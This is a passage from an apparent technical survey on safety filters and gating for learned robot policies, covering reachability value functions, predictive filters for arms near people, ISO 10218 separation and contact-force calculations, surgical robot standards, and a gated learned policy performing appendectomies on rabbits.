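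For the cart, the best action is to brake fully, so V is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. At 0.5 m and 1 m/s, V is 0.25 m. At 0.15 m and 1.2 m/s, V is −0.21 m and a crash is certain. A Simplex system's recoverable set depends on the fallback controller its designers chose, whereas V is calculated for the best possible controller. V also determines what that controller does, which is to always choose the action that leads to the highest V. A filter can leave the policy alone while V is well above zero and switch to this controller when V is near zero.

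The value function satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the value of the next one. With f(x, u) as the next state:

V(x) = min { φ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

The smallest margin from now on is either the current margin or the smallest margin from the next state onward. A computer can start with V = φ and apply the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

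This equation has too many solutions for a learning algorithm that starts from arbitrary values. If φ is never below −10, for example, a function equal to −10 everywhere also satisfies it. Researchers therefore add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ) φ(x) + γ min { φ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

*λ-Reachability* (2026) presents an equivalent equation for a fixed policy, with the signs reversed, and interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. The discounted equation has exactly one solution, which approximates the true V when γ is below 1 and approaches it as γ approaches 1.

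Computing V exactly usually takes too much computation. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) describes the traditional method, which solves for V on a grid that covers the state space. With 50 grid points per variable, the cart's position and speed give 2,500 points. A six-joint arm has six joint angles and six joint speeds, which give 50¹², or about 2.4 × 10²⁰, points. At four bytes per point, the table of values would take up about a billion terabytes. Adding the three coordinates of one hand's position would make the table 125,000 times larger.

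Neural networks can approximate V without a grid, but an error in the network can make an unsafe state look safe. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, also points out that V by itself does not guarantee a return to safety once the system leaves the safe set. This matters when a change of context tightens a limit and puts the robot outside it.

### Predictive filters and an arm among people

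A predictive filter accepts an action if it can find one safe plan that starts from the next state, so it does not need to calculate which states are safe. Black-Box Simplex uses the same idea when it stores a safe sequence of commands. Some predictive filters reject any action without a safe plan, while others modify it, as *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes.

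Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a filter of this kind for a simulated six-joint arm on a worktable. Motion-capture recordings supplied the movements of a person who walks up to the table and uses a wrench. The policy, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), chose new target joint positions every 200 milliseconds. The filter ran every 4 milliseconds, and each check took 0.5 milliseconds on average.

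Each check works as follows:

1. The filter takes the next short step of the intended motion and adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path that ends with the arm at rest.
2. It encloses each part of the arm in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, that covers the part's movement until the arm stops.
3. It does the same for the person, assuming that no joint of the body moves faster than 2 m/s.
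4. If no robot capsule overlaps a human capsule, the arm carries out the step. Otherwise it brakes, using the manoeuvre that passed the previous check.

The proof is an induction like the one for Simplex, and it starts with the arm at rest.

In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random targets. Without the filter, the policy caused a dangerous collision in about 20 percent of episodes. With the filter, it caused none, and both versions reached the target about 65 percent of the time. Most of the filtered policy's timeouts occurred because the person blocked the way. In the second experiment, the person stood on the shortest route. The unfiltered policy still collided in about 25 percent of episodes late in training and never learned to reach the target. The policy that trained with the filter learned to move around the person, because collisions no longer interrupted its practice.

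The filter guarantees that the arm is at rest before any contact, but a person can still walk into it. This happened in about 10 percent of the episodes with random targets, and it could injure the person if the arm held a knife. The filter is also cautious because its model allows for fast hand movement in any direction. With the paper's limits, a joint at full speed needs at least 0.2 seconds to stop, and the model allows a hand to move 0.4 m in that time.

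*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) reduces this caution with SARA shield, which, despite its name, is a predictive filter that does not use temporal logic. It permits contact if the arm's energy would stay below an injury limit for the body part and the shape of the tool. It also checks whether the arm could trap the person against the table or between its own links. If so, lower limits apply to sharp tools.

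To measure the benefit, the team recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated how far a robot would get along its path beside them. The figures give its progress relative to a robot with no filter:

| Method | Progress |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever a person is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Stop at the last safe moment | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, blunt tool | 92.6% |

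On a real arm, SARA shield achieved 93.7 percent, compared with 55.9 percent for stopping at the last safe moment. The gain is large, but the robot followed a fixed pick-and-place path, so the results provide little evidence of how a learned policy would respond to the interventions. The guarantee also assumes that people do not actively move into harmful contact, which is risky to rely on near a blade.

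SARA shield requires the person's position, which these experiments measured with a motion-tracking system. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) replaced that system with cameras and a neural network that predicts the person's movement. They used recorded motion to size a region around each predicted joint position so that it should contain the real joint 99.99 percent of the time. The median region had 7.6 times less volume than one calculated by assuming movement at 2 m/s in any direction, which leaves the robot more room to work.

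On test recordings, 0.016 percent of joint positions fell outside their regions, above the intended 0.01 percent. The cameras make the system more practical, but the guarantee is now statistical and applies to people who move like those in the recordings. The method also assumes that only one person is present.

### Comparing the filters

All these filters need an explicit state, but they differ in what else they require and in how they fail.

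| Filter | What engineers must supply | Guarantee, if the assumptions hold | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | A temporal-logic rule and a finite model of the surroundings | The robot never breaks the rule | A coarse model forbids harmless actions, and a fine one has too many states |
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and a valid h | The state stays where h ≥ 0 | The program has no solution, or the robot gets stuck |
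| Safety value function | Equations of motion, limits on disturbances and the values of V | The robot stays safe from every state where that is possible | The computation is too large, or a learned V is wrong |
| Predictive filter | A model for prediction, limits on human movement and a safe state to end in | A safe plan is always available | The robot stops unnecessarily because the filter finds no plan |

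Every family of filters is conservative, because a filter that must cover all possible outcomes also covers many that never happen. More computation during operation can reduce this conservatism. In *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues start with a small region of states proven safe. When the policy proposes to leave that region, their system tries to prove that the new states are safe too. If the proof succeeds, the system adds them to the region and does not interrupt the policy there again.

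Deadlock is harder to remove, because a stuck robot may be safe. Suppose the policy's target is directly behind the seated person. A barrier filter slows the approach until the knife stops at the required clearance. The policy keeps commanding the arm straight ahead, with no sideways motion, so the arm stays there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies such unwanted resting points mathematically, and also cases where the filter makes a system circle endlessly.

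Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, measured how much deadlock impairs learned arm policies. Their filter checks sampled positions around the arm's current position for collisions and estimates a region that is very likely to be safe. If a proposed movement could leave the region, the filter shortens it without changing its direction. Many filters move an unsafe action to the nearest point on the region's edge, but the researchers avoid this because the policy would then often have to work close to a collision.

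In 200 simulated episodes of moving a can between cluttered bins, the policy succeeded 73.3 percent of the time without a filter but was in collision during 31.3 percent of time steps. With X-Safe, it succeeded 66.4 percent of the time, and collisions fell to 0.04 percent of time steps. With RAIL, an earlier filter based on reachability, it succeeded 53.2 percent of the time.

When X-Safe cannot confirm a safe region in time, its fallback moves the arm towards the middle of the region it has found so far. The fallback was active in only about 4 percent of time steps, but when Beaudin and colleagues replaced it with a simple stop, success fell from 66 to 44 percent because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

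Beaudin and colleagues tested a filter on a real arm by placing an obstacle in the path of a policy that had trained without one. Without the filter, the arm hit the obstacle in all 25 runs but still completed 52 percent of the tasks. With the filter, it hit nothing in 25 runs and completed 44 percent. The filtered runs that failed did so because the fallback kept moving the arm away from the obstacle and the policy kept moving it back.

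## What must a robot working beside people check?

Every filter described so far relies on a given limit for clearance, speed or energy. In workplaces, these limits usually come from ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in February 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot as its maker ships it. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot after someone has fitted a tool, programmed a task and installed the robot. The new edition includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on people and robots working together.

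### Conformity belongs to the application

Manufacturers sell light, rounded arms as "collaborative robots". ISO avoids the term because only an application can be "developed, verified, and validated" as collaborative. An application consists of the robot and its tool, the workpieces, the task program and any supporting machinery. The load changes the risk. In ISO's example, a small hot metal bolt is harmful, while a large box of paper tissues is not.

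The standard does not apply to the home kitchen of the earlier examples, because both parts exclude household products and assume that everyone near the robot is a working adult. Suppose instead that an arm at a warehouse packing bench, where the standard does apply, cuts boxes open with a knife beside an adult packer, then wipes the bench with a cloth. The two tasks use the same arm but different tools, workpieces and programs, so proof that the wiping is safe does not cover the cutting.

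The integrator, who combines these elements into a working installation, has to assess the risk. Nelson Shea (2025) explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* that whoever does the integration takes on these duties, including a firm that buys an arm and sets it up itself. (She led the introduction of ISO/TS 15066 and works for Universal Robots, which makes such arms.) The same should apply to a laboratory that runs a VLA policy on a bench arm, because ISO counts laboratories among industrial environments. Scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can protect people in place of a fence.

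Part 1 also sorts robots into two classes. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Class I robots are so weak that they can reasonably be judged to pose no significant hazard, and their safety functions can meet a lower level of reliability. Class II contains all other robots, the vast majority. Part 1 includes a test for the greatest force a Class I arm can exert. The class describes only the robot itself, without any tool it holds. Part 2 covers the hazards that an application adds, such as a knife held by a Class I arm.

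### Three modes that already work as gates

The standard provides for three ways in which a person can share space with a moving robot.

In hand-guided control, a person leads the arm with a guiding device, and the robot moves only while they do so. A learned policy adds little here because the person directs the motion.

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance to the nearest person. The robot must slow down or stop early enough that nobody can reach it while it is still moving.

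Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch a person but keeps the force and pressure below limits that depend on the part of the body. IBF Solutions notes that installations using this mode usually have no fences and that the mode has become much more important in practice.

The 2016 specification, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, listed a fourth mode, in which the robot stands still while someone is in the shared space. The 2025 edition lists this monitored standstill as a safety function instead.

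All three modes fit the formula φ(x, c) ≥ 0. Under speed and separation monitoring, φ is the measured distance minus a required distance that changes with the robot's speed. Under power and force limiting, the context c includes the body part, whether the robot could trap it, and the shape of whatever touches it. An application can also switch between modes, for example by running the robot fast while the packer is far away and limiting its force once the packer comes close. Part 2 has a clause on these transitions.

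These gates are much simpler than the one the kitchen arm needs. Before the robot goes into service, the integrator chooses the limits, enters them as parameters and checks the settings. During operation the monitor measures a distance, a speed or a force, and does not have to recognise that the gripper is holding a knife.

### The separation distance

ISO/TS 15066 gives the smallest permitted distance between person and robot as a sum of six terms:

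S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person can walk before the robot has stopped. It equals v_h × (T_r + T_s), where v_h is the person's speed, T_r the system's reaction time and T_s the robot's stopping time. If the sensors do not measure the person's speed, the designer assumes 1.6 m/s straight towards the robot.
- S_r is how far the robot travels during the reaction time, before braking begins. At a speed of v_r, it equals v_r × T_r.
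- S_s is how far the robot travels while braking. If it brakes steadily, this is v_r × T_s / 2.
- C is the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it.
- Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the possible error in the robot's own position.

In the 2025 edition, the calculation is in an annex to Part 2 that ISO marks as normative, meaning that anyone who claims to meet the standard must follow it.

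Suppose the packer walks at 1.6 m/s and the arm moves at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm stops in another 0.3 seconds, and the last three terms together come to 0.3 m:

- Person's travel: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m
- Robot's travel during the reaction time: 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m
- Robot's travel while braking: 1 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 m
- Intrusion and position errors: 0.30 m
- Total: 1.19 m

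This is the cart's switching rule from the Simplex example, except that a person, who can move, replaces the wall. The person's movement accounts for more than half of the distance.

The result is accurate only if its inputs are. A reaching hand can move faster than a walking person, and at the 2 m/s that Thumm and Althoff assumed for their simulated arm, the total rises to 1.35 m. The stopping time can also change with the load and the arm's posture. Part 1 therefore has a normative annex on measuring stopping time and distance, and includes safety functions that keep either below a set limit.

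Keeping a robot more than a metre from people can rule out useful work at a shared bench, as Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues showed in simulations of a robot that stopped at a similar distance.

### What a slow monitor costs in metres

Now suppose that the decision to stop depends on a vision-language model that needs an extra half second to interpret the scene. Both the packer and the arm keep moving during that time, so the required distance grows by their combined speed multiplied by the delay:

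(1.6 + 1) × 0.5 = 1.3 m

The total becomes 2.49 m, more than twice the original distance. Every tenth of a second of delay adds 26 cm. A monitor as slow as a VLA policy's forward pass would add between 0.13 and 0.78 m. If the monitor checked only between action chunks, a 400-millisecond chunk would add 1.04 m.

Solving the same formula for speed gives the highest speed the arm may have at a given distance. The figures below assume that the arm always brakes at about 3.3 m/s², as in the example, so it stops sooner from lower speeds.

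| Distance to the person | Speed allowed with a 0.1 s reaction | Speed allowed with a 0.6 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.78 m/s | none |
| 1.5 m | 1.33 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.81 m/s | 0.63 m/s |
| 2.5 m | 2.23 m/s | 1.01 m/s |

With the slow monitor, the arm is not allowed to move at all when the packer is a metre away, because the packer could walk 0.96 m before the system reacted, and the intrusion and position errors add another 0.3 m.

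Engineers can avoid most of this problem by keeping the slow model out of the stopping decision. A laser scanner can measure the distance and make the arm start braking within a tenth of a second, while the vision-language model works out which limit should apply. The model's half-second delay then matters only when the situation becomes more dangerous. If the model has relaxed the limit because the arm is holding a cloth, and someone then puts a knife in the gripper, the relaxed limit stays in force until the model detects the knife. It is safer to start from the strictest limit, relax it only after the model confirms a less dangerous context, and return to the strictest limit before any tool change.

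### The speed of a permitted contact

Power and force limiting needs a different calculation because the robot may touch the person. ISO/TS 15066 models a collision as two masses, the robot and the part of the body it hits, with a spring between them that represents the body's soft tissue.

At the moment of contact, the energy available to compress the spring is ½μv². Here v is the relative speed, and μ combines the effective mass of the body part, m_H, with that of the robot, m_R:

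μ = m_H × m_R / (m_H + m_R)

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F has stored F²/(2k) of energy. Setting the two energies equal and solving for the speed gives the highest speed that keeps the force within its limit:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

The specification estimates m_R as half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the whole load. An arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load has an m_R of 10 kg.

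The force limit depends on whether the person can move away. IBF Solutions describes the two cases: in quasi-static contact the robot clamps part of the body, and in transient contact it only pushes it aside. The 2016 table sets the quasi-static limit at 140 newtons for both the hand and the chest, and allows twice that for transient contact. It gives the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, and the chest 40 kg and 25 newtons per millimetre. (The 2025 edition has its contact limits in an informative annex to Part 2, and an integrator should take current values from there.)

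For a free hand, the calculation is:

- μ = 0.6 × 10 / 10.6 = 0.57 kg
- √(μk) = √(0.566 × 75,000) = 206
- v_max = 280 / 206 = 1.36 m/s

For the chest, μ is 8 kg, √(μk) is 447, and v_max is 0.63 m/s. The force limit is the same for the hand, but the arm may hit it at more than twice the speed because a hand is light and recoils. These are relative speeds, so if the packer's hand is moving towards the arm at 0.5 m/s, the arm may move at only 0.86 m/s.

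If the arm traps the hand against the bench, the hand cannot recoil, so the calculation must use the arm's full 10 kg. Applying the same model roughly, with the 140-newton limit, gives a maximum speed of 140 / √(10 × 75,000) = 0.16 m/s. Even this limit assumes that the motors stop pushing on contact, which a position servo does not do by itself.

A sharp tool changes the answer far more, because the table also limits pressure, which is force divided by contact area. IBF Solutions notes that the pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and the force limits for broad surfaces. The lowest pressure limit for the back of the hand is 190 newtons per square centimetre, or 380 in transient contact. Under the transient limit, a surface of 0.74 cm² or more reaches the 280-newton force limit before the pressure limit. If 2 cm of a knife's edge, 0.1 mm wide, touches the hand, the contact area is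 0.02 cm², so the permitted force is only 380 × 0.02 = 7.6 newtons.

| Contact | Permitted force | Highest relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt surface, free hand | 280 N | 1.36 m/s |
| Blunt surface, chest | 280 N | 0.63 m/s |
| Blunt surface, trapped hand | 140 N | 0.16 m/s |
| Knife edge, free hand | 7.6 N | 0.04 m/s |
| Knife edge, chest | 4.8 N | 0.01 m/s |

The standard's "reduced speed" function caps speed at 0.25 m/s, nearly seven times the figure for a knife against a free hand. The knife figures are also too high. The pressure limits come from a study of when pressure begins to hurt healthy adults, but a blade drawn across the skin can cut with very little pressure.

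Power and force limiting can therefore be used with the cloth but not with the bare knife. With the knife, the arm must use speed and separation monitoring to keep its distance from people, or the integrator must cover the blade. Changing the tool at the packing bench changes the mode of protection as well as its numerical limits.

### What the integrator has to judge

Both formulas are exact, but the integrator has to choose their inputs. These include which parts of the body the arm could hit, whether it could trap a hand, how sharp the tool and the workpiece are, and how far a person can reach into the monitored area undetected. Part 2 covers both intended use and misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee, such as a packer leaning across the arm to grab a box.

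The contact limits allow more judgement than the separation distance does, because the annex on contact limits is informative, meaning it offers guidance, while the annex on separation is normative. Another informative annex covers the validation of applications that limit power and force.

An integrator who cannot tell in advance what the arm will hit has to plan for the worst plausible case. If the arm might trap a hand anywhere along the bench, the blunt-contact limit of 0.16 m/s applies everywhere, even though hands are usually free. A monitor that could establish that no hand was between the arm and the bench could allow 0.63 m/s, the limit for the chest, which is about four times as fast. This higher speed makes gating by context attractive in practice, provided that the monitor is reliable enough to protect people's hands.

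### Hot liquid, children and spoken tasks

The formulas use distances, speeds, masses, forces and areas, all of which can be the same for a cup of boiling water and a cup of cold water, even though the boiling water can scald someone. Part 2 has requirements on temperature and refers to a standard on contact with hot surfaces. However, both parts exclude hazards from loads whose nature can make them dangerous, giving molten metals, acids and bases, and radiating materials as examples. A cup of boiling water arguably belongs in this excluded group. Brunke and colleagues' rule that their robot arm must keep a cup of water away from a laptop also depends on what the load is and what it could do if it spilled.

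The standard does not cover children. If a child approaches the packing bench, the separation formula still gives 1.19 m and the contact model still gives 1.36 m/s for a hand, although the pain study tested only adults. A child's head may also be at the height of an adult's chest. A monitor that only measures distances cannot detect that its limits no longer apply. Other standards, such as ISO 13482 for service robots, cover robots outside industry.

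Tasks set in ordinary language cause a different problem. ISO counts the task program as part of the application, and the integrator assesses the application for its intended tasks. With a VLA policy, the packer might say "wipe the bench" in the morning and "cut the straps off that crate" in the afternoon. Nobody has reprogrammed the robot, but the tool, the workpiece and the motion have changed. On a plain reading of ISO's definition, this is a new application that no one has assessed. Part 2 has no clause devoted to tasks set this way.

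An integrator could give the robot a fixed list of tasks, assess each one and have the robot refuse everything else. That fits the standard well but loses much of the benefit of a general-purpose policy. Another option is to set a single set of limits strict enough for every tool within reach and every instruction a packer might plausibly give, but this is the kind of fixed limit that made the kitchen arm useless with a sponge. A monitor that sets limits for each instruction as it arrives would avoid both drawbacks, but it would be doing part of the integrator's risk assessment while the robot runs.

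### Where the standards stand in December 2026

The 2025 edition is now the basis of national standards in several large markets. European standards bodies adopted it without changes and must withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts to the European Commission's list of harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer who follows a listed standard can presume that a machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The list lapses on 20 January 2027, when a new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive under which the list was made.

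In the United States, ANSI's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2025) adopts both parts and adds a third, written in the US, for companies that use robot cells. According to The Robot Report, the full set came out on 29 October 2025. Canada's version, CSA's *Industrial robots, robot applications, and robot cells* (2026), adopts both parts with some national deviations. Nelson Shea expects ISO/TS 15066 to return eventually as a standard of its own.

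Robots that have to balance, such as humanoids, need additional rules. ISO 10218 does not cover the hazards of a robot that moves around, and the separation formula assumes that a stopped robot is harmless. But a humanoid that loses power can fall over. If it is 1.7 m tall, it can hit someone 1.7 m away, which is farther than the separation distance in the example.

A planned standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), deals with industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. According to ISO's proposal for the project, no existing or planned safety standard covered these robots, even though companies were already using them. The standard was a working draft in June 2025 and is now a committee draft under review by the responsible committee. National standards bodies have to vote on a later draft before ISO can publish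 it. This first part covers only the robots, and it again excludes homes and public places. A second part, on the robots' applications, is to follow.

China is planning rules specifically for humanoids. *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a draft plan from August. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that on 2 December the industry ministry announced a consultation on proposals for nine mandatory standards, including one on mechanical safety and one on ethical design. Under the proposed ethics standard, a robot would need the user's active confirmation before any intimate physical contact. That rule depends on what a touch means to the person, which a robot can't determine by measuring distance or force.

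## How are surgical robots regulated, and how has a learned surgical policy been gated?

ISO 10218 protects people by keeping a robot away from them or by keeping its contact with them below the pain threshold. Neither method works for a surgical patient, because the robot has to cut the patient. The separation formula would keep the scalpel more than a metre from the body, and the contact limits would rule out an incision.

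Chinzei, who led the project that wrote the first international safety standard for surgical robots, gives further reasons for separate rules in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (2019). A patient under anaesthetic cannot pull away. Nobody can see or feel some hazards, such as leaking current or infection. A mishap that is harmless outside the body can be fatal inside it.

Stopping is also a weaker remedy in surgery. When the arm at the packing bench stops, the packer usually loses only time. But a surgical arm that stopped with its jaws halfway through an artery would prolong the bleeding, and one that stopped with current still flowing through the tissue in its jaws would deepen the burn. The patient also needs the rest of the operation, so someone has to be able to take over or restart the robot.

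The surgical robot standard IEC 80601-2-77, *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC, 2019), defines a protective stop that halts motion but leaves the system able to resume. Designers can link this stop to switching off the instrument's energy.

### What the surgical standard covers

IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements to IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment. It applies to powered mechanisms that place or move an instrument inside the body. A robotic microscope is outside its scope because it carries no surgical instrument, and so is a radiotherapy robot that only sends energy through the skin. Four concepts matter most for gating:

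- **Basic safety** is protection against physical hazards such as shocks, burns and crushing. Medical limits can be very strict. Chinzei notes that IEC 60601-1 limits leakage current to milliamps or even microamps, while standards for other products allow voltages of around 10 volts.
- **Essential performance** means the functions that must keep working for the patient to be safe. The standard adds two requirements: there must be no unacceptable risk if the information needed for surgery degrades, or if control of the instrument's motion does.
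- **Interaction conditions** apply when several instruments or devices work on the patient at once and at least one delivers energy. For example, high-frequency current in a cutting tool can pass into a neighbouring instrument without any contact between them.
- **Interface conditions** apply to any functional connection between the robot and other equipment, such as the link through which a robot's controller switches on a cutting current.

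The last two concepts resemble ISO 10218's rule that safety is a property of the whole application. For example, a robot and an electrosurgical unit that are each safe alone can be dangerous when used together.

The standard does not set test methods for accuracy or repeatability, and Chinzei expects essential performance to differ between products. A manufacturer therefore has to justify its own limits, such as how far an instrument may push against the opening in the patient's body.

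People do much of the monitoring. Under a measure called continuous activation, someone watches the robot's movement throughout and reacts to any danger. A surgeon looking at the picture from inside the body cannot also watch the robot's arms outside it, so the surgical standard lets assistants or nurses share this duty.

### How the rules treat autonomy

The standard avoids calling the equipment a robot. Its introduction explains that regulators objected to the word because it implied that the machine, not the surgeon, was performing the operation. The committee agreed that the equipment "only assists the surgeon", who keeps some control or supervision.

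Chinzei confirms that the standard has no requirements specific to autonomy, because the field needed more experience before making any mandatory. The 2023 amendment did not change this. Its final draft, ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2023), mostly updates references and sets colours for indicator lights (yellow for cutting, blue for coagulation).

A second edition is in preparation. DIN's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026) lists a June 2026 draft that was open for public comment until 28 August. The draft's scope, given in IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), excludes radiotherapy equipment and does not mention autonomy. By contrast, the parallel draft for rehabilitation robots excludes devices with a level of autonomy of zero (IEC, 2026).

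IEC TR 60601-4-1, *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), is a separate, non-mandatory technical report that gives guidance on autonomy. It defines autonomy as a system's capacity to do its job based on its current state and what it senses, without human intervention. It divides a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and executing it. A machine can do some of these while a person does the others. Manufacturers can rate the degree of autonomy with a verbal description, a binary classification or a weighted score.

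One of the technical report's most important messages, according to Chinzei, is that more autonomy does not necessarily mean more risk. Autonomy creates no new hazards, but it can create new ways for a hazardous situation to arise. A cutting current burns tissue the same way whether a surgeon or a policy switches it on, but with a policy, the surgeon may have stopped following the operation closely and may notice a mistake too late. ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* lists a planned replacement for the technical report, and a working group has prepared a draft of the replacement.

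Surgical robots have a five-level autonomy scale. At Level 1, the robot assists while the surgeon directs its movements. At Level 2, it performs a task the surgeon has chosen, and at Level 3 it proposes a plan and carries it out once the surgeon approves. A Level 4 robot makes decisions under supervision, and a Level 5 robot operates alone. According to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, 86 percent of the surgical robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are at Level 1, 6 percent are at Level 3, and none are at Level 4 or 5.

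Publicly, the FDA still assumes that a surgeon is at the controls. Its page *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* says such a device "is not actually a robot" because it can operate on a patient only while a person directly controls it. But the agency has already dealt with more autonomous functions. In an August talk, *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, Agler (2026), a deputy office director at the FDA, gives the example of a system that moves the camera by itself to keep an instrument in view.

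Agler warns that adding autonomy can change a device's regulatory class. The FDA now treats surgical robots as Class II, or moderate risk, and a maker can usually get one cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. An autonomous version may need premarket approval, which requires the maker to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. A policy that cuts tissue would probably face this stricter route, since no similar device is on the market. The FDA has not yet issued specific guidance. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a document on robotically assisted surgical devices as "under construction".

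### A learned policy removes an appendix

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a policy of this kind on live rabbits. To their knowledge, it was the first learned policy to cut tissue with high-frequency current (electrosurgery) in a living animal.

The operation was a laparoscopic appendectomy, in which the surgeon works through small openings in the abdomen and watches video from an endoscope, a camera inserted into the body. Each instrument passes through a trocar, a tube set in the abdominal wall.

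To collect training data, a surgeon operated on four rabbits with ordinary hand-held instruments fitted with motion sensors. This produced 849 usable demonstrations totaling 135 minutes. Most were rehearsals in which the surgeon pressed the electrosurgery pedal with no current flowing. Each rabbit provided only one cut with current, so at most four demonstrations show the current cutting tissue.

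The policy is a diffusion policy, a neural network that refines random numbers into a sequence of actions. It receives the endoscope picture and each instrument's rotation, tilt and depth. It outputs 16 actions at a time, which specify how each instrument should move, how far its jaws should open and whether the current should be on.

The team then used the policy to control two robot arms on four other rabbits, all on the same day. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and could take it back at any moment.

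| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy completed the operation | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Time under policy control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | none |
| Time with current on | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | none |
| Largest trocar error | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | none |

In each completed operation, the instruments went from the approach to the final cut in a single run, without the surgeon touching them. All four rabbits survived the following week, and the team found no gross abnormality.

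### Five gates on the cutting current

The system switches on the current only if all five of these conditions hold:

1. The policy's output for electrosurgery is above a set threshold.
2. The policy has requested current twice in a row.
3. The jaw of the cutting instrument is closed.
4. The system is in its armed state.
5. The operator's interlock permits the current.

The threshold and the repetition rule only filter the policy's own output. They can block a brief or low-confidence error, but they will pass an error that the policy repeats with high confidence.

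The jaw condition uses information the policy does not have. Yee and colleagues left the jaw's position out of the policy's inputs because a policy given that input learned to keep a closed jaw closed. The gate checks the jaw to prevent an open instrument from burning whatever it touches. The last two conditions depend on people, who decide whether electrosurgery is appropriate.

None of the five conditions checks what the jaw is holding. If the jaw closed on a loop of bowel instead of the appendix, the first four conditions could still be met, and only the operator could prevent the burn. A gate that recognised the tissue would need its own vision system, which would bring reliability problems.

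The logs show 10.8 seconds of cutting under policy control. The jaw was closed in all 108 samples from that time, and its opening never exceeded 0.7 percent. The gate is meant to ensure this, but the same result would also have occurred if the policy had never requested current with the jaw open. Yee and colleagues do not report how many requests the gates blocked, so the result does not show how much the gate contributed.

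The team had also set acceptance limits before testing the policy on held-out demonstrations. The false activation rate was 0.019, against a limit of 0.05, and the missed activation rate was 0.032, against a limit of 0.30. The looser limit for missed activations makes sense because a missed activation delays the cut, while a false one can burn healthy tissue.

### Limits on the trocar and the joints

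Two other gates monitor the arms' geometry. An instrument should pivot where it enters the body, because sideways movement there pulls on the abdominal wall. The system aborts if the trocar error, the distance between the instrument's shaft and that pivot point, exceeds 5 mm.

Under policy control the error never exceeded 0.84 mm, about a sixth of the 5 mm limit, so the gate was never tested under policy control. Every reading above 5 mm that day came while a surgeon was steering the arms remotely. This does not prove that the policy was gentler than the surgeon, because the two did different work.

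The policy exceeded a 10 mm limit in 3 of 16 simulated runs, but did not exceed it in 18 minutes on a real robot with a rabbit cadaver. The difference could come from flaws in the simulator or from how few situations the real tests covered.

Yee and colleagues also found that accuracy on recorded data was a poor guide to safety. They compared versions of the policy in which they had retrained different amounts of the image network. As they retrained more of it, the error in predicting the surgeon's actions fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs with a trocar violation rose from 6 to 69 percent.

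On the rabbits, the policy carried out three actions, at five per second, before it planned again. An instrument at the controller's speed limit of 50 mm/s could travel 3 cm in those 0.6 seconds. In simulation, replanning after every action raised violations from 19 to 69 percent. A monitor that keeps interrupting a policy's planned sequences of actions could therefore make its behaviour worse.

In the fourth case, the joint-limit governor, which stops an arm before a joint reaches the end of its range, aborted the run before the policy could act. The surgeon completed the operation by hand. A robot arm can often hold an instrument in the same position with several combinations of joint angles, and when the surgeon handed over control, the left arm was in one that left it little room to move.

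Before each handover, the surgeon also checked whether six readings fell within the range of the demonstrations. All six did for the first rabbit, but only four did for the second and third, and those runs went ahead anyway. This check was therefore a warning, whereas the governor could block the run.

### Why the surgeon had to supply the phase

The policy receives only 0.2 seconds of history, which may be too little to show whether a grasper holding the appendix is about to lift it or the cutting instrument should approach. Yee and colleagues therefore gave the policy the current phase as an extra input. The four phases are approaching with the grasper, lifting, approaching with the cutting instrument, and cutting. Two further inputs are estimates of how much of the phase has passed and how long remains until the next one.

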